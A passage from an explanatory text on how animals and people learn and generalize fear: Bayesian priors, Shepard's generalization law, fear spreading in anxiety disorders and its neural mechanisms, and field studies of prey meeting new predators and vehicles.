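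Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations with modern dangers. People learn that guns and electrical outlets can hurt them, but these are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone to fear them. In one experiment, responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than responses to outlets. In another, responses to snakes lasted longer than responses to guns, even though the outcome was a loud noise, which fits a gun better. But responses to snakes did not last significantly longer than responses to household objects in that experiment, which weakens the result. In a third, a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by a loud noise worked about as well as a snake followed by a shock. Öhman and Mineka think the pointed gun was already so alarming that little learning was necessary. They also accept that strong cultural associations may give a modern object the same kind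 of advantage as an ancient one.

In another method, people judge how often a shock follows each kind of picture when the order is random. In several of these studies, people began by expecting shocks after both ancient and modern dangers. By the end, they had given up this expectation for outlets or weapons but still overestimated how often shocks followed snakes or spiders. Even people who were very afraid of damaged outlets corrected their estimates. Often only people who already fear snakes or spiders make this error about them, so it may help maintain a phobia without explaining how the phobia began.

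### Preparedness as a prior

These results can be described with Bayes' rule, which states how a probability should change with evidence. A *prior* is the probability before the evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if dangerous})}{P(\text{evidence if safe})}$$

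Suppose a monkey inherits a 2% prior that snakes are dangerous and a 0.02% prior that flowers are. It then sees a companion panic once in front of each. Suppose also that panic is 20 times as likely in front of something dangerous as in front of something safe, and that the monkey avoids anything with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. Under the rule behind the smoke detector principle, that threshold is right when the harm is ten times as bad as avoidance.

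| | Snake | Flower |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | 2% | 0.02% |
| Prior odds | 0.0204 | 0.0002 |
| Odds after one panic (× 20) | 0.408 | 0.004 |
| New probability of danger | 29% | 0.4% |
| Does the monkey avoid it? | Yes | No |

Like the laboratory-reared monkeys, the monkey fears neither object at first. The same experience then raises the snake above the threshold for fear but leaves the flower far below it.

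The example also shows where this simple model fails. A second panic would raise the estimate for the flower to 7% and a third to 62%, yet the observers in the flower group saw 144 displays and did not become afraid. They may have started with an extremely low prior. More plausibly, repeated films of the same two monkeys did not count as 144 independent pieces of evidence, or the monkeys' learning does not follow Bayes' rule closely.

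Slow extinction requires something else, because a prior can differ in firmness as well as in level. Imagine two people who both expect a shock after half of the pictures they are about to see. The first holds this belief about snakes as firmly as if 30 of 60 earlier pictures had brought a shock, and the second holds it about outlets as if 3 of 6 had. Each then sees 24 pictures, 8 of them followed by a shock. Their new estimates are

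$$\frac{30+8}{60+24} \approx 45\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3+8}{6+24} \approx 37\%$$

The true rate was 33%, so the firmer belief is still far from correct after the same evidence. This resembles the judgments about snakes and outlets, in which expectations were similar at the start but different at the end.

Bayes' rule works the same way whether a prior comes from natural selection or from childhood stories about snakes, so a good fit to the rule cannot show where the prior came from. But the origin does affect which dangers the prior covers. Marks and Nesse (1994) argue that inherited tendencies leave people with too much fear of ancient dangers such as snakes and too little of new ones such as cars. An inherited prior assigns a car a level of danger closer to that of the flower, even though cars kill far more readily than garter snakes.

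## Experiments on how a learned fear spreads to new things

Fear generalization can protect an animal from dangers that neither it nor its ancestors ever met, provided that they resemble one it has met. An earlier fright with a car may help a person avoid a van, for example, but an inherited readiness to fear snakes won't. Most experiments on fear generalization try to establish how much resemblance is needed, and what kind.

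### The generalization gradient

To measure how far a learned fear spreads, an experimenter trains an animal on one cue, tests it on a graded series of others and plots its responses as a curve called a *generalization gradient*. The earliest demonstrations of generalization, in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, used food instead of fear. Dogs that had learned to expect food after a tone of, say, 1,000 Hz also salivated at other tones (Dunsmoor and Paz, 2015, *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*). Fear gradients have a similar form. The response is typically strongest to the trained cue and weakens as the other cues seem more different from it, according to *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*.

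An animal might respond to a 1,100 Hz tone because it mistakes it for the tone it learned to fear. It might also hear the difference and still expect the same outcome, and only then is it guessing about something it knows to be new. *To be or not to be afraid* (2014), an article from India's National Centre for Biological Sciences, emphasises this second possibility.

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization follows the same law across species and senses, provided that the experimenter measures *psychological distance*. This is how different two things seem to the subject, which researchers can estimate from judgments of similarity or from how often the subject confuses them. If *g*(*d*) is the response to a cue at distance *d*, as a fraction of the response to the original, the law is roughly

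$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

The constant *k* sets how steeply the response falls. With *k* = 0.6, a cue one step away produces 55% of the original response, a cue two steps away 30%, and a cue four steps away 9%.

Shepard derived this shape from what the animal does not know. After a shock follows one tone, the animal can infer that the tone lies within some range of dangerous tones, but not how wide the range is or where it begins. If the range is *s* steps wide and could lie anywhere around the tone, the chance that it also includes a tone *d* steps away is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. Suppose that widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps are equally likely:

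| Steps from the original tone | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 | Average chance of danger | Shepard's law, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 63% | 22% | 17% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 13% | 9% |

The average falls quickly at first, as the narrow ranges drop out, and more slowly once only the wide ones remain. An animal that behaved this way would be generalizing sensibly even if it could tell all the tones apart.

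Shepard's original version covers only one training example and one new item. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it to several examples in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*. When all the dangerous examples lie close together, a wide range becomes less plausible, because it would probably have produced more scattered examples. Similarly, people learning new concepts tend to generalize only to the narrowest category that fits the examples, according to *We have nothing to fear but everything*.

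### How a safe cue shifts the peak

An animal that learns to fear one cue and also learns that a similar cue is safe can show its strongest fear response to a new cue, one that differs from the safe cue even more than the dangerous cue does. This effect is called *peak shift*. The classic explanation, which Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, is that fear spreads from the dangerous cue to similar cues, safety spreads from the safe cue in the same way, and the animal responds to the difference between the two.

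Suppose that a shock follows a blue-green colour at position 0 on a scale, but never follows a greener one at position 2. Let fear spread as a bell curve with a height of 100, and safety as one with a height of 60:

$$R(x) = 100\,e^{-x^2/8} - 60\,e^{-(x-2)^2/8}$$

At the dangerous colour, the response is 100 − 36 = 64. One step further from the safe colour, at position −1, it is 88 − 19 = 69. The animal has never seen this bluer colour, but fears it more than the one that came with the shock. This shift depends on the bell curves having rounded tops. Subtracting one of Shepard's sharply pointed curves from another of the same steepness would leave the peak at the dangerous colour.

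Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Fear Generalization Gradients and Perceptual Classification*, tested how a safe cue affects the spread of fear in people. Two groups received shocks with the same blue-green colour, but the safe colour was at the blue end of the scale for one group and the green end for the other. When the researchers then showed colours on both sides of the dangerous one, the two groups' skin conductance gradients were lopsided in opposite directions. Because the dangerous colour was the same for both groups, its properties cannot explain the difference.

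Chickens also show peak shift with colours. *Generalization of color by chickens* (2007) reports that experience quickly changes how widely they generalize. The steepness of a gradient is therefore not fixed by a species' eyesight.

### Wider gradients in anxious people

Shmuel Lissek and colleagues applied this method to anxiety disorders, using circles of different sizes. For example, a shock sometimes follows a large circle but never a small one, and the researchers then test circles of intermediate sizes. In healthy people the gradient is usually curved, and only the circles most like the dangerous one produce much fear. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* that the gradient in patients tends to be closer to a straight line.

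One common index of this difference is the average response to the two trained circles minus the average response to the circles in between. If someone rates six circles, from safe to dangerous, as 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 for arousal, the trained circles average 5 and the others about 3.9, so the index is 1.1. If the ratings instead rose in equal steps from 2 to 8, the index would be zero, which indicates wider generalization even though the ratings of the two trained circles are the same.

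*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 studies. The 439 participants with anxiety-related disorders generalized fear significantly more than the 428 in the comparison groups, and the difference did not detectably depend on the diagnosis or the method. *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022) is a second meta-analysis of fear generalization in pathological anxiety. A 2026 study protocol, *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, describes the increase across both meta-analyses as "modest but consistent".

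However, a difference between groups may be of little use for predicting who is anxious. Stegmann and colleagues calculated five indices of generalization in one sample of 1,175 healthy people and another of 256, and none was related to anxious traits. Between the two halves of the test, the indices were only moderately consistent for ratings and poorly consistent for skin conductance, and such inconsistency can hide a real relationship. The participants were also healthy, so the result does not contradict the findings in patients.

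Comparisons between patients and others also do not establish whether wide generalization leads to an anxiety disorder or the disorder widens generalization. The 2026 protocol describes a study that will follow adolescents and adults over time, which should help to separate these possibilities.

### How a stronger shock broadens fear

The smoke detector principle predicts that a fear will spread further when the harm is worse, because a worse harm lowers the probability of danger at which an animal should respond. If the harm is twice as bad as what the animal loses by responding, this threshold is 50%, and an animal with the estimates in the table above should respond only to tones up to one step from the original. If the harm is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the animal should respond to tones up to four steps away, even though its estimates of the danger are the same.

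Supriya Ghosh and Sumantra Chattarji (2015) found this kind of broadening in rats and traced it to individual neurons. They played the rats two tones and followed one with a mild shock. The rats soon showed more fear of that tone than of the safe one. In their amygdalas, neurons that responded selectively to the dangerous tone far outnumbered those that responded to both. When the researchers made the shock stronger, the same rats became afraid of the safe tone too, although no shock had ever followed it. Five to six times as many neurons now responded equally to both tones, according to NCBS, including some that had previously responded to them differently.

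A second round of training with the mild shock did not have this effect, so extra training alone cannot explain it. Ghosh and Chattarji also found that the spread of fear required activity in the lateral amygdala, but not in the auditory cortex. When they used a drug to activate a signalling pathway that made lateral amygdala neurons more excitable, the rats' fear generalized. These results suggest that the stronger shock changed what the safe tone meant to the rats more than how it sounded.

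People show the behavioural part of this pattern. Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) found that fear of a tone spread more widely when the outcome was more intense.

Other experiments indicate that keeping a fear specific also requires certain neurons to be active. Grosso, Santoni and colleagues (2018), in *A neuronal basis for fear discrimination in the lateral amygdala*, identified neurons that were active when animals had to judge new, ambiguous cues. These neurons only partly overlapped with the ones involved in fear. After the researchers destroyed them, the animals feared the new cues more widely, but they still remembered the original fear and could learn that it no longer applied. Fear can therefore spread because more neurons respond to everything or because an animal loses neurons that help it tell things apart.

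Vincent, Aguilar-Alvarez and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism beyond the amygdala. In *An amygdala-cortical circuit for encoding generalized fear memories*, they found that fear spread to new places only if signals from the amygdala reached the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, during the original learning. At least part of the later generalization therefore depends on how the brain first stores the event.

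*How the brain produces generalized fear* (Li and Spitzer, 2025) describes a slower process. Mice given a mild foot shock feared only what had accompanied it. A strong shock also produced a general fear, which took three days to appear. During that time, neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brainstem, changed one of the chemical signals they release. This change required the stress hormone corticosterone, which did not cause general fear on its own but did when combined with a mild shock.

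It isn't clear how these mechanisms fit together. Ghosh and Chattarji's rats feared the safe tone a day after the stronger shock, too soon for a process that takes three days. The species and the tests differed, so both a fast and a slow mechanism may exist.

### Fear of a category

Dangers of the same kind don't always look alike. A wasp and a jellyfish look very different, but a person can think of both as things that sting. Dunsmoor and colleagues (2011) therefore tested whether people's knowledge of categories affects what they learn to fear.

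In such experiments, volunteers see many different pictures from two categories, such as animals and tools, and receive a shock after some of the pictures from only one category. They then respond more strongly to new pictures from that category than to new ones from the other. For example, after shocks with pictures of several animals, volunteers would expect a shock with an animal they had not yet seen in the experiment. *Conceptual fear generalization in PTSD* (2020) applied the method to 46 military veterans, half of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder, because clinicians had observed that such patients' fears spread to conceptually related things.

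A learned fear spreads further through a category when it starts with typical members. People readily infer that what is true of sparrows is true of other birds, but they are more hesitant to generalize from penguins. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014), in *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, found the same asymmetry in fear, which spread from typical members to atypical ones but not the other way. This suggests that people use ordinary reasoning about categories to decide what to fear.

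The precautions people take against a threat may follow a different rule. Kesim, Pittig and Wong, in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, studied precautions with a hypothetical cost. Training with *atypical* members of a category made people take precautions more widely. People may infer from dangerous members at the edges of a category that the whole category is dangerous, as the Bayesian version of Shepard's law would predict for scattered examples.

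Volunteers who see pictures of animals and tools might respond to visible features rather than the category, because most animals have eyes and rounded bodies and most tools do not. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, removed this possibility by inventing the categories. They trained volunteers to match abstract figures to one another until the volunteers treated them as two groups of four, so that only the matching task linked the figures in each group. They then paired one figure with an electric shock. Fear spread to the other three in its group, both in skin conductance and in the volunteers' expectations of a shock.

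Learned safety spread less than learned fear. When the researchers repeatedly showed the figure that had been paired with a shock, but without the shock, the volunteers became less afraid of the whole group. When the researchers repeatedly showed one of the other figures without a shock, the volunteers still feared the original figure. Their caution was reasonable, because harmless experience with something similar is weak evidence against a danger they had experienced directly.

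*Symbolic or derived generalization of fear and avoidance in humans* (Boldrin, Quigley and Dymond, 2025) reviews research on fears that spread between physically different things that people have learned to connect.

Category-based fear comes closest of the mechanisms described so far to recognising a new harm by its kind. A looming detector needs a particular pattern on the eye, and a prepared fear needs something like a snake. A category can include members with no sensory feature in common, so a person can fear something unfamiliar as soon as they know what sort of thing it is.

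But these experiments start from categories that the volunteers already know, or that the researchers have just taught them. "Animal" and "tool" are also not kinds of harm, and the shocks have nothing to do with whether something is an animal or a tool. The experiments show that fear can spread through an existing category, but not that people who experience several unrelated harms will form a category of "things likely to injure someone" and recognise its next member. This mechanism would not help people recognise a danger that fits no category they know.

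### Predators and their relatives

Some of the best evidence that animals can identify real predators by generalizing comes from fish and tadpoles. Researchers teach these animals a predator's smell by putting it into the water together with an *alarm cue*, an extract from the injured skin or crushed bodies of the same species. Later they add the smell alone and measure how much less the animals move or feed.

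In 2007 Maud Ferrari and colleagues used this method to teach fathead minnows to fear lake trout. Chivers, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Background risk influences learning but not generalization of predators*, summarise the results and report a similar experiment on woodfrog tadpoles. Brown, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Generalization of predators and nonpredators by juvenile rainbow trout*, trained hatchery trout that had never met a predator. In all three species, the response depended on how closely the new fish was related to the one the animals had learned to fear:

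| Animal trained | Predator it learned | Relatives it also feared | Fish it did not fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathead minnow | Lake trout | Brook trout (same genus); rainbow trout (same family), less strongly | Pike, sucker |
| Juvenile rainbow trout | Pumpkinseed sunfish | Longear sunfish (same genus); rock bass (same family), weakly | Yellow perch |
| Woodfrog tadpole | Rainbow trout | Brown trout and brook trout (same family), less strongly than the original | Goldfish |

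The minnows extended their fear to smells similar to the one they had learned to fear, which works because related fish tend to smell alike and hunt similar prey. They did not fear pike, which eat fish, so they had not learned to recognise predators in general. Griffin and colleagues found a similar pattern in tammar wallabies in 2001. Wallabies trained to fear foxes also feared cats but not goats, perhaps because foxes and cats both have forward-facing eyes.

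A fish's smell may depend on its last meal as well as its species. *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators* reports that after damselfish learned to fear a fish-eating wrasse, their response to a new species appeared to depend on what that species had eaten. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by feeding all four of their predators the same food. In the tadpole experiment, the trout ate trout pellets and the goldfish ate flakes, but Chivers and colleagues starved all the fish for 48 hours before collecting their smells, which should have removed most of the difference due to diet.

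Fish can generalize safety too. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues exposed young trout to pumpkinseed smell twice a day for three days without any alarm cue. When the researchers then paired the smell with alarm cues, the trout failed to learn that pumpkinseeds were dangerous. They also failed to learn this about longear sunfish, but they could still learn to fear rock bass and yellow perch. Safety therefore spread less far than danger, which had spread weakly to rock bass. The researchers had expected this asymmetry, because a trout that wrongly trusts a predator risks its life and will also be slower to learn from a warning.

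### Risk and the breadth of generalization

Minnows generalize more widely from a more dangerous predator. In 2008, Ferrari and colleagues found that minnows taught that brown trout were a serious threat also feared rainbow trout, while those taught that brown trout were a mild threat did not. Ferrari's doctoral thesis, *Threat-sensitive learning and generalization of predator recognition by aquatic vertebrates* (2009), explains that fish can learn how dangerous a predator is from one event because a higher concentration of alarm cue indicates a greater danger. The result resembles the effect of stronger shocks on rats, and the smoke detector principle predicts both.

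Tadpoles warned five times about the smell of rainbow trout responded more to brown trout, a close relative, than tadpoles warned once, but less to brook trout, a more distant relative. Greater certainty that rainbow trout are dangerous would strengthen the response to their closest relatives. Five warnings about the same smell are also evidence that only a narrow range of smells is dangerous, which could explain the weaker response to brook trout.

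Chivers and colleagues expected that a generally dangerous environment, where an unfamiliar fish is more likely to be a predator, would also broaden fear. To create this danger, they exposed half of their tadpoles to the smell of injured tadpoles twice a day for eight days. They then trained tadpoles to fear rainbow trout and waited nine days before testing, so that any general fear of new smells would fade. That fear apparently faded, since untrained tadpoles did not respond to any of the fish. Trained tadpoles from the dangerous environment responded more strongly than other trained tadpoles, but the pattern across fish species did not change significantly.

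Each group had 30 to 35 trained tadpoles, so a large effect would probably have been visible. But the researchers point out that two exposures a day may have been too mild, and that using two close relatives and one distant species is a coarse test of how broadly the fear spreads.

### When a broad fear helps and when it disables

An overly broad fear harms people with anxiety disorders mainly through avoidance, which can take over their social and working lives. Avoidance also keeps the fear going, because a person who stays away from every dog never finds out which ones are friendly. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that training people to tell a dangerous cue from similar harmless ones reduced their avoidance of the harmless ones. The training narrows their fear but doesn't require them to stop fearing the dangerous cue.

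A broad fear helps only if it leads to the right response. *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?* (Brilot, Bateson and colleagues, 2012) models a bird that faces both cats and hawks. The bird can escape into a tall tree, which protects it from cats, or into dense cover, which protects it from hawks. A simplified version of the calculation shows when a risk of hawks should make the bird more ready to flee from cats.

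Suppose that escaping costs 1 unit and that an attack costs 10 if the bird keeps feeding or escapes the wrong way. With a 6% chance of a cat and no hawks, feeding costs 0.6 on average, so the bird should keep feeding. Now add a 6% chance that a hawk is there instead, which raises the average cost of feeding to 1.2. If the tree is useless against hawks, flying into it costs

$$0.94 \times 1 + 0.06 \times 10 = 1.54$$

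and the bird should still keep feeding. If the tree protects it from hawks as well, flying there costs only 1, and the bird should go. The added danger justifies general wariness only when the same response works against both predators, at least in part. Mallard ducklings face the opposite situation, since diving to escape a hawk takes them towards the pike.

Brilot and colleagues were also surprised to find that difficulty in telling the two predators apart does not by itself favour general wariness. They suggest that animals extend a defence to similar-looking predators because a response that works against one will usually work against the other. By the same reasoning, they predict that animals that get used to people will also become less wary of other predators, but only those they escape in the same way.

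## Field observations of animals facing new predators and machines

A minnow that has learned to fear lake trout is also wary of brook trout, but this helps only if the next predator resembles the last one. Sometimes the environment changes too much for this to work. People bring rats and foxes to places that never had them, wolves return to forests after a century away, and cars approach faster than most predators. These cases test an animal's defences out-of-distribution, that is, against threats unlike the ones that shaped those defences.

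Field studies can show whether a defence saves lives and how it changes over generations, which laboratory experiments with a monitor can't. But researchers rarely choose which populations lose their predators, and an island without foxes may also have less food or a different climate. Some species that failed to cope with a new predator are now extinct, so studying only the survivors may make prey look more adaptable than they are.

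### Tame lizards on remote islands

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. He thought they had lost the habit of fleeing because predators there were rare or absent. Researchers now measure this tameness by *flight initiation distance*, which is how close a threat gets before the animal starts to flee. The threat is usually a person walking at a steady pace.

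In *Island tameness*, Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compiled published flight initiation distances (how near a person is when the animal flees) for 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands, leaving out populations that were used to people. People could get closer to island species than to mainland species, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. Lizards fled from farther away if they belonged to larger species or if the person walked faster. Among the 25 island species, distance from the mainland, body length and walking speed together accounted for 65% of the variation in flight initiation distance.

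Local conditions seem to affect how tame island lizards are more than ancestry does. Statistical models that took the lizards' family tree into account fitted the data worse than models that ignored it. This counts against the alternative explanation that island lizards are tame because lizards from already tame families are better at colonising islands.

Predation is the obvious local condition, because predatory mammals reach nearby islands more easily than remote ones, but Cooper and colleagues did not measure it. Better evidence comes from a lizard found only on Ibiza, Formentera and nearby islets, which flees sooner on islets with more predators. Another lizard population became tamer within 30 years of its introduction to an island with less predation.

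Isolation on islands doesn't always make animals tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of lizards escaped when researchers tried to catch them on seven islands, compared with 14% on the neighbouring peninsula. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that specimen collectors had made the island lizards wary. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an unusually defensive island population of rattlesnakes.

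A short flight distance also doesn't show that a lizard has failed to recognise a threat. The lizard may see the person but have a high threshold for running, like the open-field deer mice. The smoke detector principle favours a high threshold where predators are rare, because most flights would waste time and energy, but that threshold becomes dangerous when people introduce cats.

### Moose and returning wolves

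Moose in the Teton mountains of Wyoming lived for decades with almost no wolves or grizzly bears. The biologist Joel Berger compared them with moose in Alaska, where both predators had remained. According to the UAF Geophysical Institute, four in ten calves reached their first birthday in one Alaskan river basin, compared with nine in ten at a site in Wyoming. Wyoming moose therefore lost little by not being afraid, as long as the predators stayed away.

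Berger exposed moose to recordings of predators and to predator smells. Wong reported in *Scientific American* that moose in predator-free areas were six times less likely to recognise these cues than Alaskan moose, which often stopped feeding or took up a defensive posture.

*Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (Berger, Swenson and Persson, 2001) found that moose mothers became hypersensitive to wolf howls after returning wolves killed their calves. A Newswise press release, *Yellowstone moose have lost some spring in their step*, reports a fivefold increase in sensitivity. The researchers conclude that prey can become highly vulnerable after only 50 to 130 years without dangerous predators, but can adjust within a single generation.

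Berger takes the speed of this change as a sign that moose already had mechanisms for avoiding predators. If so, the change resembles the laboratory monkeys' rapid learning about snakes. But mothers that lost calves probably also lived where wolves were more common, so they may have heard more howls and met more wolves. To show that moose are prepared to fear howls in particular, researchers would need evidence that losing a calf does not make them equally afraid of a harmless sound.

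Moose in Scandinavia have not adjusted in the same way. Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, reconstructed wolf attacks from tracks in the snow. In one set of 32 attacks, wolves killed 14 of the 54 moose (26%), two to ten times the rate in North American studies. Wolves were just as successful in territories they had occupied for up to 21 years as in new ones. However, only 11 of the 122 attacks in the full data came from territories held for ten years or more, so the study could have missed a slow improvement in the moose's defenses.

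Differences between the wolves might explain part of the gap between the continents. Scandinavian wolves were about 25% heavier than those on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior that supplied some of the comparison data, though no heavier than those in Alaska. Sand and colleagues also examined pack size, snow depth and several other factors, but none convincingly explained the gap.

One proposed explanation is the moose's history with predators. Moose in central Scandinavia had lived without wolves for 120 to 150 years, compared with 40 to 50 years for some of the North American populations. In the meantime, hunters, often with dogs, had become the main danger. Hunting caused about 95% of moose deaths in recent decades and remained a greater danger than wolves even inside wolf territories.

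A moose that stands its ground can often hold off wolves, but it gives a hunter an easy shot. North American moose stood their ground against attacking wolves much more often than Scandinavian moose. Researchers in Sweden caught newborn calves on 131 occasions, and the mother stayed nearby only three times. In North America, capture teams normally need a helicopter to separate a mother from her calf. Scandinavian moose may therefore recognise that wolves are dangerous but use a defence better suited to people.

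*Behavioral effects of wolf presence on moose habitat selection* (2021) notes that wolves are 10 to 20 times more likely to kill a moose in clear-cuts and young forest than in other habitats, but that earlier Scandinavian studies found little or no sign that moose changed their habitat use in response. Young forest also has the most winter food, so staying there may be worth the risk.

### How long naivety lasts

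Ecologists distinguish several ways prey can be naive. According to *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, prey may fail to recognise a new predator, recognise it but respond ineffectively, or respond well and still lose to a better hunter. They may also over-respond, for example by hiding so long that they go hungry. Death counts alone cannot distinguish the first three, and over-responding may cause no deaths.

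Researchers disagree about whether naivety is common. If prey need many generations to evolve a suitable response, they should be warier of native predators than of introduced ones, and least wary of introduced predators that arrived recently or are very different from the native ones. Wallach (2022) tested these predictions in a global meta-analysis and found that the available research did not support them. Another global meta-analysis found that prey were naive towards introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Naivety was strongest when the introduced predator had no close relative among the native predators, and it declined with time since the introduction.

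The red fox is native to North America and Israel but reached Australia only in the nineteenth century. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* describes an experiment that put out food with fox scent in deserts in all three places and measured how much small mammals left behind. An animal that feels at risk stops feeding sooner and leaves more. The scent made small mammals warier to a similar degree in all three regions.

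The Australian animals are not naive about foxes now, but they may have been when foxes first arrived. They have had more than a century to adapt, and any species that couldn't recognise foxes may have disappeared before anyone tested it. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* argues that an introduced predator cannot stay new forever, because prey that avoid extinction must learn or evolve.

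Experience with a similar predator may shorten the process. According to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, bandicoots (small marsupials) avoid domestic dogs on the Australian mainland, where their ancestors lived alongside dingoes, but island bandicoots do not. This could be an evolutionary counterpart to the way individual fish extend a learned fear to a predator's relatives.

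The evidence from skinks, a family of lizards, is less consistent. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites a study in which skinks avoided black rats on an island where they had lived with Pacific rats for about 3,000 years. But the bandicoot paper cites one in which Pacific island skinks responded to the smell of Pacific rats and ignored that of black rats. Avoiding an animal and responding to its smell are different behaviors, so both results could be correct.

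### Cowbirds and pickup trucks

Cars and aircraft are a harder test because no native predator closely resembles them, but animals seem to treat them as predators. To study how this response fails, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015, *Speed kills*) showed films of an approaching pickup truck to brown-headed cowbirds, a North American songbird. They placed wild-caught birds, three at a time, in a chamber with a large monitor as one wall. They varied the playback speed so that the truck appeared to approach at between 60 and 360 km/h. Each of the 140 groups saw only one approach.

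The birds began to flee when the truck appeared to be about 28 metres away, and this distance did not depend significantly on its speed. If *D* is the distance at which a bird leaves and *v* is the vehicle's speed, the warning time is

$$t = \frac{D}{v}$$

In a separate field test, DeVault and colleagues found that a cowbird needs about 0.8 seconds to travel three metres from a standing start, roughly enough to clear one lane. With *D* = 28 m, the rule gives these results:

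| Vehicle speed | Metres per second | Warning time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 16.7 | 1.68 s | 0.88 s |
| 120 km/h | 33.3 | 0.84 s | 0.04 s |
| 180 km/h | 50.0 | 0.56 s | 0.24 s too late |
| 240 km/h | 66.7 | 0.42 s | 0.38 s too late |
| 360 km/h | 100.0 | 0.28 s | 0.52 s too late |

The rule fails at speeds above 28/0.8 = 35 metres per second, or 126 km/h. This agrees well with the experiment, in which birds generally left too late once the truck's speed exceeded 120 km/h. The same bird would have 2.8 seconds to escape a hawk attacking at 10 metres per second. To have as much warning from a vehicle at 240 km/h as from one at 60 km/h, the bird would have to leave at 112 metres, but even the most cautious group left at 81 metres.

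A looming detector that reacts when an image reaches a fixed size, like the one in locusts, would make birds flee any one vehicle at a fixed distance and flee a larger vehicle from farther away. The researchers doubled the truck's frontal area with a fabric screen, but this made no difference. They suggest this may be because the screen added only width, or because the image was already well above the size that triggers a response.

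The films were silent, and all the birds were male. In earlier outdoor experiments, caged cowbirds fled from a real vehicle when it was about 36 metres away, which would raise the critical speed to about 160 km/h. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but a bird that always flees at the same distance cannot escape in time if the vehicle is fast enough.

In *Effects of Vehicle Speed on Flight Initiation by Turkey Vultures*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2014) used carcasses to attract free-living vultures to roads, then drove a truck straight at them. In 17% of approaches at 90 km/h, the vulture left 1.7 seconds or less before the truck would have hit it. This happened in 4% of approaches at 30 km/h and in none at 60 km/h. In *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, Guenin, Pakula and colleagues (2024) found that mallards were less likely to try to escape from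 simulated vehicles at night, although those that did try left themselves more time.

People can also misjudge approaching vehicles. In simulated road crossings, pedestrians who judge by a vehicle's distance are more likely to be hit than those who judge by the time until it arrives, according to *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses*.

### Evolutionary traps

An *evolutionary trap* arises when a cue that once led animals to a good decision now leads them to a bad one because the environment has changed. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach this takes them to the sea, but near a town it can take them to the street lights.

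Cowbirds that flee when a threat is 28 metres away usually had enough time to escape from predators, which approach more slowly and predictably than vehicles. The bird still detects a truck and flees from it, but 28 metres may not leave enough time. Other defences fail on roads even if the timing is right. DeVault and colleagues mention deer that freeze and turtles that withdraw into their shells in front of cars. Freezing can prevent a predator from noticing a deer, and a shell can resist teeth, but neither helps against a vehicle already heading for the animal.

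Learning only partly helps animals escape such a trap, because a collision usually kills the animal that could have learned from it. Animals may even learn to ignore vehicles if the ones they encounter do them no harm. But in a European study that DeVault's team cites, birds fled earlier on roads with higher speed limits, though the actual speed of the approaching car made no difference. The birds may have learned which places are dangerous without learning to judge speed.

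### A cuttlefish that hides its approach

Unlike a road, which is dangerous by accident, a predator can evolve to exploit the limits of its prey's threat detection. The broadclub cuttlefish, for example, hunts crabs, which rely heavily on motion to detect approaching predators. As the cuttlefish closes in, it turns its head white, spreads two arms wide and sends dark stripes moving down its head and arms.

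Santon, Troscianko and colleagues (2025), in *Stealth and deception*, tested whether the stripes hide the approach. They tethered 55 shore crabs, one at a time, above a floating ball that let them walk in place in front of a monitor. The crabs saw ellipses that expanded over ten seconds and were plain, had still stripes or had stripes moving downwards. When the ellipse contrasted strongly with the background, crabs were less likely to react if its stripes were moving. Still stripes did not have this effect.

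A computer model of motion vision suggests why. The researchers scored how well the motion in each image lined up in one direction, from 0 for motion spreading evenly in all directions to 1 for motion in a single direction. The plain ellipse scored 0, the one with still stripes 0.09 and the one with moving stripes 0.92. In films of wild cuttlefish taken from near the crab's position, the score was 0.56 with the stripe display and 0.09 with a similar posture without stripes. The stripes therefore mask the outward motion of looming with stronger downward motion. They would probably also suppress the response of a circuit like the fruit fly's LPLC2 neurons, which motion towards the centre inhibits.

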